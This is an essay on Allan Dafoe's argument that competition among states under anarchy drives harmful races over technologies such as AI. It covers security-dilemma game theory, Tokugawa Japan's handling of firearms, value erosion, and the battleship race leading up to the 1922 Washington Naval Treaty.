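# Interstate Anarchy, New Technology and Mutually Harmful Competition over AI

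## The argument and the game theory it rests on

In the study of international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can make and enforce rules. It does not mean disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and spend most years at peace, but no court or police force can make a government keep its promises.

People have long argued that anarchy among states becomes dangerous when a powerful new technology arrives. Each state may feel it has to adopt the technology because its rivals might, and the competition can leave all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. People have made this argument about battleships and nuclear weapons, and now make it about artificial intelligence (AI). But scholars who study cooperation without a ruler argue that norms, treaties, inspection and deterrence can restrain rivals, even if such arrangements break easily.

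### The premises

The main statement of the argument for AI comes from Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, the first chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Dafoe is a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and later joined Google DeepMind. He does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. No authority above states can make and enforce rules for them.
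2. Some technologies give the states that adopt them an advantage over the states that do not.
3. A state cannot safely ignore a rival's adoption of such a technology.
4. When all of them adopt it without limit, the result is stable, because no state gains by stopping alone. Yet some feasible pattern of shared restraint would leave every one of them better off.

If all four hold, competition can keep states in a low-welfare equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by leaving alone. Welfare here means how well an outcome serves each state by its own lights, and "low" compares the outcome with another that was available, not with the past. A country can grow richer all through an arms race and still do worse than it would have done under a treaty. (What serves a government may also differ from what serves its people, a complication that most of the theory sets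 aside.)

Dafoe's weaker conclusion is that rivalry between great powers makes bad outcomes more likely and harder to govern. He points to the roughly $2 trillion a year that the world spends on its militaries, to some 2,000 nuclear warheads on high alert, and, more tentatively, to poor provision against climate change and pandemics. His closing paragraphs offer a much stronger conclusion, qualified with "perhaps", that humanity cannot flourish in the long run if technology keeps growing more powerful while the great powers go on competing. He reaches it by analogy. In the late 1920s some military analysts expected unstoppable bombers to drop poison gas on cities. They were wrong about the timing and the weapon, but they foresaw the strategic logic of the nuclear era. Those who later predicted nuclear apocalypse have also been wrong so far, and Dafoe suggests that they too may have had the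 logic right. The analogy is suggestive, but a forecast is hard to refute if missing its date doesn't count against its logic.

Some invented figures show how much more the strong claim requires than the weak one. If rivalry carries a 1 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe every year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through five. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each century, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe settles at about 13 per cent rather than falling to zero. So the strong claim holds only if the risk doesn't die away, or if competition makes some slower loss inevitable. Dafoe's candidate for the slower loss is "value erosion", the gradual disappearance of anything valued that puts its holder at a competitive disadvantage. The weak claim requires only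 that the risk be higher than it would be under a working restraint regime, meaning any norm, treaty, inspection system or settled deterrence that makes it in each state's interest to hold back while the others do. Even the strong claim doesn't lead straight to world government, since Dafoe warns that a political cure for anarchy could end in global totalitarianism.

Few people dispute that states lack an enforcer or that some technologies shift power. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe mentioned the game theorist Robert Powell's view that practically every failure to cooperate results from the lack of an enforcer. On this view, if the parties could commit themselves to a judge, the judge could settle the rest. Dafoe's chapter deals with general purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which are used in so many activities that a state can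 hardly be a great power without them. He counts AI as one.

The claim that rivals cannot ignore adoption is more contentious. In the same interview, Dafoe recalled an old saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". When one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, all the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed the adoption of foreign inventions, because they want to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion. This supports the idea that states adopt technology under pressure, but it does not show that they end up worse off. Much of what countries have copied from one another has made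 them richer.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely does not plan its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but replied that the fear of losing ground to an adversary can still drive reform at home. His example was Britain's electricity supply, which stayed in local hands until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and the country moved towards a national grid. He had argued earlier that much of the pressure works through people who anticipate threats without waiting for a war, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. That seems right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether leaders are responding to a threat they have internalised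 or to an ideology of national greatness. Dafoe acknowledged this difficulty.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave what became the standard explanation of why states race even when they prefer restraint and none of them wants to attack. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and those states respond in kind. Unlike bars on a house's windows, an army built for protection can also be used to invade, so neighbouring states have to plan for that. The result can leave every state worse off, even when all of them would be content to keep things as they are.

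Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the railways would offset each other, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be neither better nor worse off. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

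Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. A government that is certain its own arms threaten nobody will read every objection as proof of bad intent. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming that the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A government that understands the dilemma can still make the opposite mistake, because it may not know which kind of rival it has. In Jervis's account, the British in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

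The dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. Jervis argued that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. When neither is true, waiting is risky and states find it very hard to reassure each other. The severity also depends on a state's margin of safety. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. A technology that reduces a state's margin of safety moves it from Britain's position towards Austria's.

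### Restraint when cheating pays

Two games make the reasoning exact. In both, two states each choose whether to hold back or arm. A state's payoff is T (temptation) if it arms while the other holds back, R (reward) if both hold back, P (punishment) if both arm, and S if it holds back while the other arms.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | With the new technology | Trust dilemma | With a harsher penalty for lone restraint |
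|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arms, the other holds back (T) | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both arm (P) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone (S) | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| What restraint requires | weight on the future of at least 0.5 | at least 0.75 | confidence in the other of at least 2/3 | at least 6/7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by arming whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so in a single round both arm and get 1 each, although 3 each was there for the taking. Repetition changes this. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that each side holds back for as long as the other always has, and arms for ever after the first breach. A state that keeps the bargain gets R in every round, worth R/(1−w) in all. A state that breaks it gets T once and P ever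 after, worth T + wP/(1−w). Multiply both by (1−w), and keeping the bargain is at least as good when R ≥ (1−w)T + wP. Rearranged, that is

w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T=5, R=3 and P=1 the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A technology that raises T to 9 and leaves R and P alone lifts it to 6/8, or 0.75. States that weigh the future at 0.6 could have kept the old bargain and cannot keep the new one, though their patience and their intentions are exactly what they were. (With T at 9, S has to lie below −3. Otherwise two states would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other than by both holding back. The table uses −4, on the thought that a prize which brings the winner more will often cost the loser more.)

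The weight w reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the game will continue. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that governments discount later rounds partly because a change in the game may cut the stream of benefits short. Suppose a government values next year at 0.9 of this year, and a technology has a 20 per cent chance each year of ending the contest by giving someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The government's effective weight on the future is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is enough for the old bargain but below the 0.75 that the new one needs. Oye makes a similar distinction between military choices. Yearly decisions about arms budgets resemble a repeated game, while a surprise attack, when offence is dominant, is close to a one-time game because it changes every later option.

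The speed of detection also matters. If a cheat can expect n rounds of advantage before the other side notices and responds, then wⁿ has to reach the threshold. For two rounds, w must be at least about 0.71 with the old payoffs and 0.87 with the new. The basic argument for inspection is that it shortens the time a cheat can benefit.

Permanent punishment is also the harshest threat the game allows, and real governments seldom want to carry it out. Under Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, a state could cheat once, hold back through one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. To rule that out, w must also be at least (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 before the new technology and 6/7 after it.

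The formula sometimes favors restraint. A weapon that makes an all-out contest ruinous lowers P, which makes the threat of breakdown more frightening. If T stays at 9 and R at 3 while P drops to −5 and S to −6, the threshold falls to 6/14, about 0.43, lower than it was before the weapon existed. Deterrence works partly in this way. But Jervis warns that once mutual arming becomes the worst result for both sides, worse even than giving way, the game turns into Chicken, and each side has a reason to look reckless so that the other will back down.

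### Restraint when only doubt stands in the way

In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. In Rousseau's story, a group of hunters will all eat well if each keeps his post until they catch the stag, but a man who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the rest with nothing. For states in this game, mutual restraint is each side's first choice and is an equilibrium. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, and states can end up there simply because they doubt one another.

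Let p be the probability that the other state will hold back. With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, a state that holds back expects 4p, and a state that arms expects 3p + 2(1−p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice when p is at least 2/3. Now suppose that new technology lowers S, the payoff from holding back alone, to −4. Holding back is then worth 4p − 4(1−p), or 8p − 4, and is the better choice only when p is at least 6/7. A government that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back should therefore hold back in the first case and arm in the second, even though the only change is that misplaced trust has become more harmful.

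Talk can do similar damage by lowering p. In an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*), Dafoe argued that an arms race can start merely because one side believes the other thinks a race is under way. The example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark spread around the world as a sign of Russian intentions, but Putin had apparently made it off the cuff to students showing him their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI because a race would be dangerous.

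Which game describes AI depends on how governments weigh the benefits of coming first against dangers that the winner would share. A formal model from RAND centres on this trade-off. A third possibility is what Oye calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers the race to a mutual halt. In that case, there is no common interest for anarchy to frustrate, and the premise that shared restraint would leave everyone better off is false. Oye relays the advice that anyone who observes a conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why a shared interest went unrealised. The advice is useful here because governments that want to win a race have a strong incentive to say they would gladly call it off.

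### The counter-argument

Oye starts from the observation that states have fought wars and formed concerts of powers, engaged in arms races and agreed to arms control, all under the same anarchy, with no ruler above them. Anarchy therefore cannot by itself explain the failures of cooperation. The counter-argument is that states may find restraint in their interest if they expect to keep dealing with one another, can see what the others do and can respond in kind, and that governments can deliberately create these conditions.

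The core of the argument comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who made the case for reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Under Tit-for-Tat, what a state does today affects how it can expect to be treated tomorrow. Oye accepts this but names two requirements. A state must be able to recognise a breach, which is hard when the parties define the breach differently or can hide what they do. It must also be able to control its own response, and arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one first. Cooperation also gets harder as the number of players grows. If the trust dilemma involves three rivals who decide independently, and one defector is enough to spoil the result, a state needs about 87 per cent confidence in each of them, compared with 67 per cent for a single rival. With the harsher penalty,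 it needs 95 per cent confidence in each of the three.

Governments can alter most of these quantities. They can buy weapons that defend better than they attack, which lowers their own T and makes S less frightening for the other side. They can station troops on an ally's troubled frontier, which makes their own promise harder to break. Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other at every step and a single betrayal does little harm. Inspection helps for the same reason, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a rival will want in ten years.

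Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, added institutions to the argument. A dominant state often plays a large part in creating international regimes, as the United States did for the world economy after 1945. But Keohane argued that cooperation can outlast that dominance, because a regime supplies information and makes each new agreement easier to negotiate. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) combined the two ideas, arguing that whether reciprocity works depends on how issues are connected and on the institutions within which states negotiate. They also argued that perceptions are always significant and often decisive.

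Alexander Wendt's 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, takes the role of perceptions much further. Wendt argues that states learn whether they are enemies, rivals or friends by dealing with one another, rather than starting with fixed interests that anarchy then frustrates. In his view, self-help is a practice that states have built up and could in principle unlearn. Jervis gives an example that fits this view, in which Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed after Hitler's rise. The games above can represent such a change only by rewriting the payoffs, which is roughly Wendt's complaint about them. But he offers little guidance on how fast hostile states can unlearn their habits, which matters if a technology is moving quickly.

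The cooperation theorists also face criticism from within game theory. According to a summary of Oye's essay, James Fearon objected in 1998 that the prisoner's dilemma describes how states might enforce a bargain but not how they choose its terms. When the future matters a great deal, the terms do too, and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones, so a high w may make an agreement harder to reach as well as easier to keep.

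Dafoe's chapter does not reject any of this, and it discusses norms, treaties and third-party inspectors as ways out of a race. But Dafoe also lists reasons, from earlier work with Waqar Zaidi, why AI should be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, and most of them can be expressed in the terms of the games. AI has far more civilian value, so limiting it sacrifices more, which lowers R. A three-hundredth warhead adds little to an arsenal, but each further advance in AI may keep adding to a state's power, which keeps T high. Expertise is spread more widely, so there are more players. The computer hardware that inspectors could count has both peaceful and military uses, so cheating may take longer to detect. Any inspection regime also faces the transparency–security trade-off, because inspection intrusive enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected state to attack. These differences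 don't make restraint impossible, but almost all of them shift the thresholds in ways that make it harder to sustain.

### What would count as evidence

Jervis observed in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the two main schools in this debate disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states seek security, rather than about how much conflict there is. Counting wars or treaties will therefore do little to settle the debate.

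A race supports the argument only if the states in it would have preferred a mutual halt. The best evidence for the argument would be a case where rivals wanted limits and could verify compliance, but still broke the limits out of fear or temptation, especially soon after a technical change had raised the gains from cheating or cut the warning time. Restraint supports the counter-argument only if states gave up something worth having. Strong evidence would be a case where rivals left a valuable military technology alone for decades, despite real chances to cheat and with no dominant power forcing them to abstain.

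The strong claim is harder to test. Decades without a catastrophe could well result from luck as well as from restraint, and nobody would be around to study the worst outcomes. Near-misses, changes in warning times, and whether restraint regimes last longer with practice are better evidence than survival alone, because they bear on whether the risk is dying away.

All of this depends on knowing what governments wanted, which is unclear even in famous cases. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control after 1945, so he declined to treat the episode as a clean test of whether such control could work.

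## Japan's return to firearms and industry after 1853

The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, wanted order at home and little contact with foreigners, and it restricted firearms for some two centuries. American steamships arrived in 1853. Within two decades, a new government had replaced the shogunate and was importing Western industry as fast as it could.

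Dafoe wrote his thesis on technological determinism, roughly the view that technology has a momentum of its own and shapes societies more than their members' intentions do. He looked for a society that had chosen to resist the demands of military and economic competition, and settled on Japan because the outside pressure there is easy to see. He told 80,000 Hours that the pressure is harder to see in most cases because people internalise it or copy powerful foreigners for status.

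### Perry's visit and the mechanism

In Dafoe's telling, the shogunate gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until Japan had lost the skill. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy came to open the country to trade, with ships that could move upwind without sails. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags so that they could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which put a modernising government in power under the emperor. The new government sent people abroad to collect books on every industrial art.

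Dafoe explains the turnaround with "levels of selection". At the lowest level, people can build whatever they like. But a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it has to compete economically. It also has to survive military competition, because a stronger neighbour can take what a peaceful society has built. (His thesis put the natural environment above both, since a society can beat all its rivals and still prove unsustainable.) A society can therefore refuse a rival's technology for a while before it has to adopt it or lose resources. Economic competition matters even without an invasion. Milner and Solstad point out that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and differences in how intensively they use it account for much of the gap in development between them.

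The mechanism works even though wars are rare. Perry did not have to fight one, because the officials who met him could work out what a second visit might bring. A sensible ruler would act before any fleet appeared. Suppose, for illustration, that an invasion has a 1 per cent chance of coming in any year, and that a country without modern industry needs thirty years to build it. A ruler who starts today still runs a 26 per cent risk of invasion before the work is done. Waiting for the fleet to appear would leave the country facing it with thirty years of building still to do.

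Japan's record suggests that foresight alone is not enough. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026), a survey of firearms in the Tokugawa period, lists several writers who saw the danger before Perry arrived. Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that only foreign weapons would let Japan resist foreign influence. Sakuma Shōzan criticised the capital's coastal defences in 1842, and in 1845 Fujita Tōko proposed temporarily allowing foreign trade so that Japan could modernise and avoid China's fate. The shogunate did little. Rearmament threatened the regime because the regional lords would also get the new weapons, and when the shogunate finally let them rearm, some grew too powerful for it to control. So foresight works well only when the people who foresee the threat hold power and don't fear the remedy more than the threat.

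### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The story that Japan forgot how to make guns resembles one that Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made famous in 1979. In *Giving Up the Gun*, Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and lived almost without them for more than two hundred years. If he was right, Japan would be a striking example of a society that gave up a valuable weapon because it preferred to live without it.

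Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in an article also called *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their evidence, much of it from local gun registers. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 firearms and the warrior class only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Most of these guns were used to hunt or to drive boar and deer off the crops. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation nationwide.

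The shogunate controlled guns. From 1607 it authorised only one town, Nagahama, to make them, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they produced any, so that poverty would not tempt them into unauthorised sales. Dafoe was probably referring to this arrangement when he mentioned paying people not to build. But the craft survived, and gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism. Samurai turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

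Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is therefore wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them, so it still fell behind countries that developed new ones. Galindo García reports that the Japanese knew of flintlocks, the European successor to their matchlocks, from 1643, and that a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, yet flintlocks never became more than diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

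Before the Tokugawa, Japan was divided among warring lords with no effective ruler above them, and guns spread quickly. In the traditional account, the lord of Tanegashima bought two from Portuguese traders in 1543 and told a swordsmith to copy them. By 1545 three centres were making them, and by the invasion of Korea in the 1590s about 30 per cent of Japanese troops served in firearm units. Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, finds that in most respects Japan reacted to firearms much as the rest of Asia did. The arms competition ended because one family, the Tokugawa, defeated its rivals. The Tokugawa could limit what the lords bought because they ruled over them, kept their wives and heirs in the capital, effectively as hostages, and drained their finances with compulsory journeys there.

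Japan's restraint became possible once anarchy among the lords had ended, and it gave way when a threat arrived from outside, where the shogun's authority did not reach. It is therefore not an example of rivals under anarchy agreeing to hold back, and it fits Dafoe's argument better than Perrin's version would have. The counter-argument also has some support. According to Enomoto, lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Rebellious peasants brought guns to protests to signal with, and lords who shot at them risked losing their legitimacy and the shogunate's favour. A norm can evidently limit the use of a weapon that both sides own, at least with an enforcer in the background.

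### How long an island can opt out

Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that only the sea had made Japan's choice possible. Had Japan been on the steppes of Asia, fear of invasion would have kept its rulers focused on defence. The sea let Japan fall so far behind in technology that eventually the sea no longer protected it.

China also fell behind in gunnery, even though it was not an island. According to a 2016 review of *The Gunpowder Age*, the historian Tonio Andrade argues that a century of warfare drove Europeans to improve their gun designs, iron and powder-making. China made no such improvements because it had enjoyed a long period of relative peace before the Opium Wars. Neither Japan nor China had a nearby rival strong enough to punish neglect, Japan because of the sea and China perhaps because of its size.

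A rough calculation shows how such protection runs out. Suppose a country is safe until its rivals are ten times as strong as it is, and that their lead grows by a fraction r each year. It can then opt out for

ln 10 / ln(1 + r) years.

If a tenfold technological lead is dangerous, a barrier lasts about 231 years when the lead grows at 1 per cent a year, and 47 years when it grows at 5 per cent. Doubling the protection, so that only a twentyfold lead is dangerous, adds 70 years in the first case and 14 in the second. These figures are invented, and the first result is close to the length of Tokugawa rule only by coincidence. But the general pattern seems right, that even a very good barrier delays the danger only briefly when technology moves faster.

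The calculation is also generous because it treats the barrier as fixed, whereas steam power made Japan's rivals stronger and the Pacific easier to cross. Steam also helped to build the railways, factories and shipyards on which the guns depended. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe write that general purpose technologies such as the steam engine have arguably had deeper military effects than particular weapons. A state might do without one kind of gun for a long time, but it could hardly do without steam power.

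### Human choices and outside pressure

Social constructivists, the historians and sociologists who came to dominate the study of technology after the 1980s, would explain Japan's return to firearms and industry differently. They study inventors, officials and users closely, and find competing ideas, dead ends and designs, such as the bicycle's, that could have turned out otherwise. In Japan, they would point to the factions that fought over what to do after 1853 and to the particular reformers who won. Their view also has a moral side, since people who say that competition left them no choice may be excusing a choice they made.

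Military historians also disagree about how far technology determines events. *War and Technology* (2009), an essay from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, argues that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force does, but that it creates possibilities rather than determining what happens. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. In *Guns and Government*, a comparison of Europe and Japan, Stephen Morillo suggests that the determinist account of gunpowder is popular partly because it is simple, while its critics offer more complicated explanations and have not agreed on one.

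Dafoe answers that the two camps observe at different scales. Some scientists who study waves might show that wind makes ripples, and others that a thrown stone does. If a traveller then reported that water everywhere rises and falls with the position of the Moon, both groups would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because they couldn't see how the Moon could pull on water. Similarly, a historian who studies one workshop for five years will rarely see a war, even though wars are constant over five centuries. Dafoe grants that a large-scale pattern without a mechanism is a challenge, and he offers military and economic competition as the mechanism.

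The analogy is a good reply to anyone who denies that large patterns exist, but it doesn't establish how much this particular mechanism explains. The comparison with China is more useful for that, because both countries faced the same Western powers at about the same time. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) describe the threat as a critical juncture for both, after which Japan built a stronger state and modernised while China's response was more limited. China, centralised for much of its history, gradually disintegrated. It built large shipyards and an armoured steam fleet, but Japan defeated it in 1894–95. Andrade attributes the defeat to China's political institutions rather than a gap in technology.

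Dafoe can accept all of this, because in his mechanism a state either adapts or loses resources, and China lost resources. External pressure determined what a country would lose by failing to adapt, and domestic politics determined which country failed. But a theory that allows both outcomes fits almost any single case. It does rule out a state declining a powerful technology without suffering for it, yet Tokugawa Japan did that for two hundred years. The theory is therefore much better at predicting where a system of states will end up than when it will get there or what any one government will do. That limits its use to people trying to restrain a technology, for whom a delay of two hundred years matters.

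The argument from anarchy also requires that everyone ended up worse off, and the case does not establish that either. Japan industrialised and grew richer. But after fighting no foreign wars since the 1590s, it began to put pressure on its neighbours, first on China and later on much of Asia. It is hard to say whether the Japanese would have freely chosen this trade-off, and the samurai and the peasants would probably have given different answers.

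### Value erosion

Value erosion is the slower loss that Dafoe expects from competition. It can affect anything that rivals might give up for an advantage, not only safety. His present-day examples include privacy, relative equality and well-functioning markets. He cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress, according to which breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Concern about foreign competition thus became an argument against making markets more competitive at home. Dafoe fears that, in the long run, the countries, organisations or autonomous AIs that spread will be those best adapted to competition, whether or not anyone would have wanted them.

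A common objection is that competition has not worked like this so far. States have competed fiercely for the past two hundred years, while people have become much healthier, richer and freer. Those who raise it usually add that individuals have steered history before, as the founders of the United States did, and can do so again.

Dafoe replies that the good outcome depended on the kind of labour industrial technology happened to require. Machines made human labour more productive, and knowledge economies rewarded educated workers who were free to think and move. A state that wanted wealth and power therefore had a selfish reason to treat its people fairly well. Earlier revolutions were less beneficial, and the adoption of farming did not obviously improve people's lives. AI could end this favourable period if it replaces more labour than it assists, and if governments come to need less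 support from their citizens.

The reply is persuasive as a warning, but if competition once rewarded education and freedom, it does not always erode what people value, and its effect depends on the technology. The historical claim is also better supported for education than for freedom. Meiji Japan introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 but kept a tax qualification for voting until 1925, and it became a great power in between. Perhaps industrial states needed educated workers but could manage for a long time without giving them freedom.

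Much then depends on how far keeping the value slows a state's growth. Suppose two states start equally strong, but one grows at 5 per cent a year and the other at 4 per cent because it spends the difference on something its people care about. After a century the first is about 2.6 times as strong. If the second becomes vulnerable once its rival is one and a half times as strong, it has about 42 years. If keeping the value slows its growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, it has more than four centuries. An economy that AI had made enormously productive might support its citizens with very little loss of growth, in which case a state that did so would fall behind only slowly. But a government might also gain a competitive advantage by ending that support, and citizens whose work and loyalty the state no longer needed would have less power to object. Dafoe thinks governments may find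 slow erosion easier to notice and manage together than a sudden catastrophe, though it may also fail to get their attention in time.

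## The battleship race and the Washington Naval Treaty, 1906–1936

Britain and Germany tried to limit their battleship race before the First World War and failed. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan (which by then had the world's third-largest navy), France and Italy agreed to scrap many battleships and stop building new ones. The limits lasted until the end of 1936. Battleships were then the main measure of naval strength, so the treaty is a good test of whether rivals can restrain themselves when nobody can enforce their agreements.

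### HMS Dreadnought and the race with Germany

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four guns of that size. Its steam turbines also made it faster than any of them. Britain had more of these older battleships than any other country, so it lost the most when the new ship outclassed them. Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, argues that the ship reset the naval race to zero, and that the British accepted this because they expected to build faster than the Germans. This overstates the reset, since Britain kept its shipyards and its money. Britain also had little to gain by waiting, because the United States had authorised two battleships with similar guns in 1905, and Japan had started one.

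Germany had begun a large battleship programme in 1898. Its architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which would have a chance of winning in the North Sea and might pressure Britain into treating Germany as an equal. Germany adopted the new type of ship in 1906, building three a year, and went up to four a year in 1908 (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Until then the British had worried at least as much about France and Russia. In 1909 they became alarmed that Germany might secretly be building even faster, while Germans feared a sudden British attack.

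The ships also became more expensive. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, a set of teaching materials, Dreadnought cost £1.85 million and HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million. British naval spending rose 69 per cent, from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £52.8 million in 1913–14. When war began, Britain had built or was building 45 battleships and battlecruisers of the new type, and Germany 26.

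Nineteen British ships and eleven German ones would have given almost the same ratio with 41 fewer ships, saving about £76 million even at Dreadnought's price. But the smaller fleets would have been less stable, because a break-out, a rapid move to a military advantage before the others can respond, is more rewarding when fleets are small. If Germany had built four ships a year for two years and Britain had not responded, Germany's eleven ships would have become nineteen, enough for parity. With the larger fleets, the same building would have given Germany 34 ships against Britain's 45.

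Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper, turned this idea into a model. Two equal states repeatedly choose whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack, and the arms accumulate. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender. Provided that the prize is worth the expense, both states build until one more unit, unanswered, would no longer be enough to win. If each has a units, that happens when a + 1 < ma, or

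a > 1/(m − 1).

If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, they stop at one unit each. If it needs twice the strength they stop at two, and if it needs only a quarter more they go on to five. A race can therefore end without a treaty. Dreadnought sent Britain and Germany back to the low numbers at which a single year's building matters most, which helps to explain why four German ships a year caused such alarm. (Britain and Germany were not equals, of course. When one state can build faster than the other, it ends up with more weapons in Fearon's model, and there is some risk of war on the way.)

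The two governments did discuss limits, most famously when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Britain wanted a fleet at least 160 per cent the size of Germany's, while Tirpitz wanted a German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which would have held Britain to 150 per cent. With a British fleet of 45 ships, Germany would have had at most 28 under Britain's target and 30 under Tirpitz's. Despite this small difference, Bönker concludes that the talks had no chance of success. Britain wanted to keep a clear superiority more cheaply, whereas Tirpitz, who could block any agreement, wanted to end that superiority. Most of Germany's civilian foreign policy elite would have accepted a deal. The race was wasteful for both countries, but it is weak evidence that anarchy alone caused the waste, because Tirpitz did not want a halt on any terms that Britain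 would have offered.

### The terms of 1922

When Germany lost the war, it also lost its fleet, which left the United States, Britain and Japan as the leading competitors. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, convened a conference in Washington in November 1921, and less than three months later these three countries, France and Italy signed a naval treaty. Its main limits applied to capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. His Majesty's Stationery Office published the full text as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

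| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Equivalent in ships of the maximum size | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The totals for the three largest navies were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed to a ten-year "building holiday" from 12 November 1921, during which they would start no capital ships except two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.

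Under the treaty, the United States listed 28 ships for scrapping, 13 of them still under construction. Britain listed 20 completed ships, including the 15-year-old Dreadnought, and four more that were under construction or planned. Japan listed ten completed ships and six under construction, and gave up eight others that it had not yet started. The three countries had to make most of these ships unfit for battle within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

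### Why the powers could agree

Money was a large part of the reason. According to a U.S. Navy account of the conference, many people opposed high defence spending after the war, and governments in Britain, France and Italy expected to benefit politically from limits. President Harding saw the same opportunity at home. Japan's naval building plans were a heavy burden on its much smaller economy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that the ratio would also restrain the Americans, who could otherwise outbuild Japan by far more than five to three.

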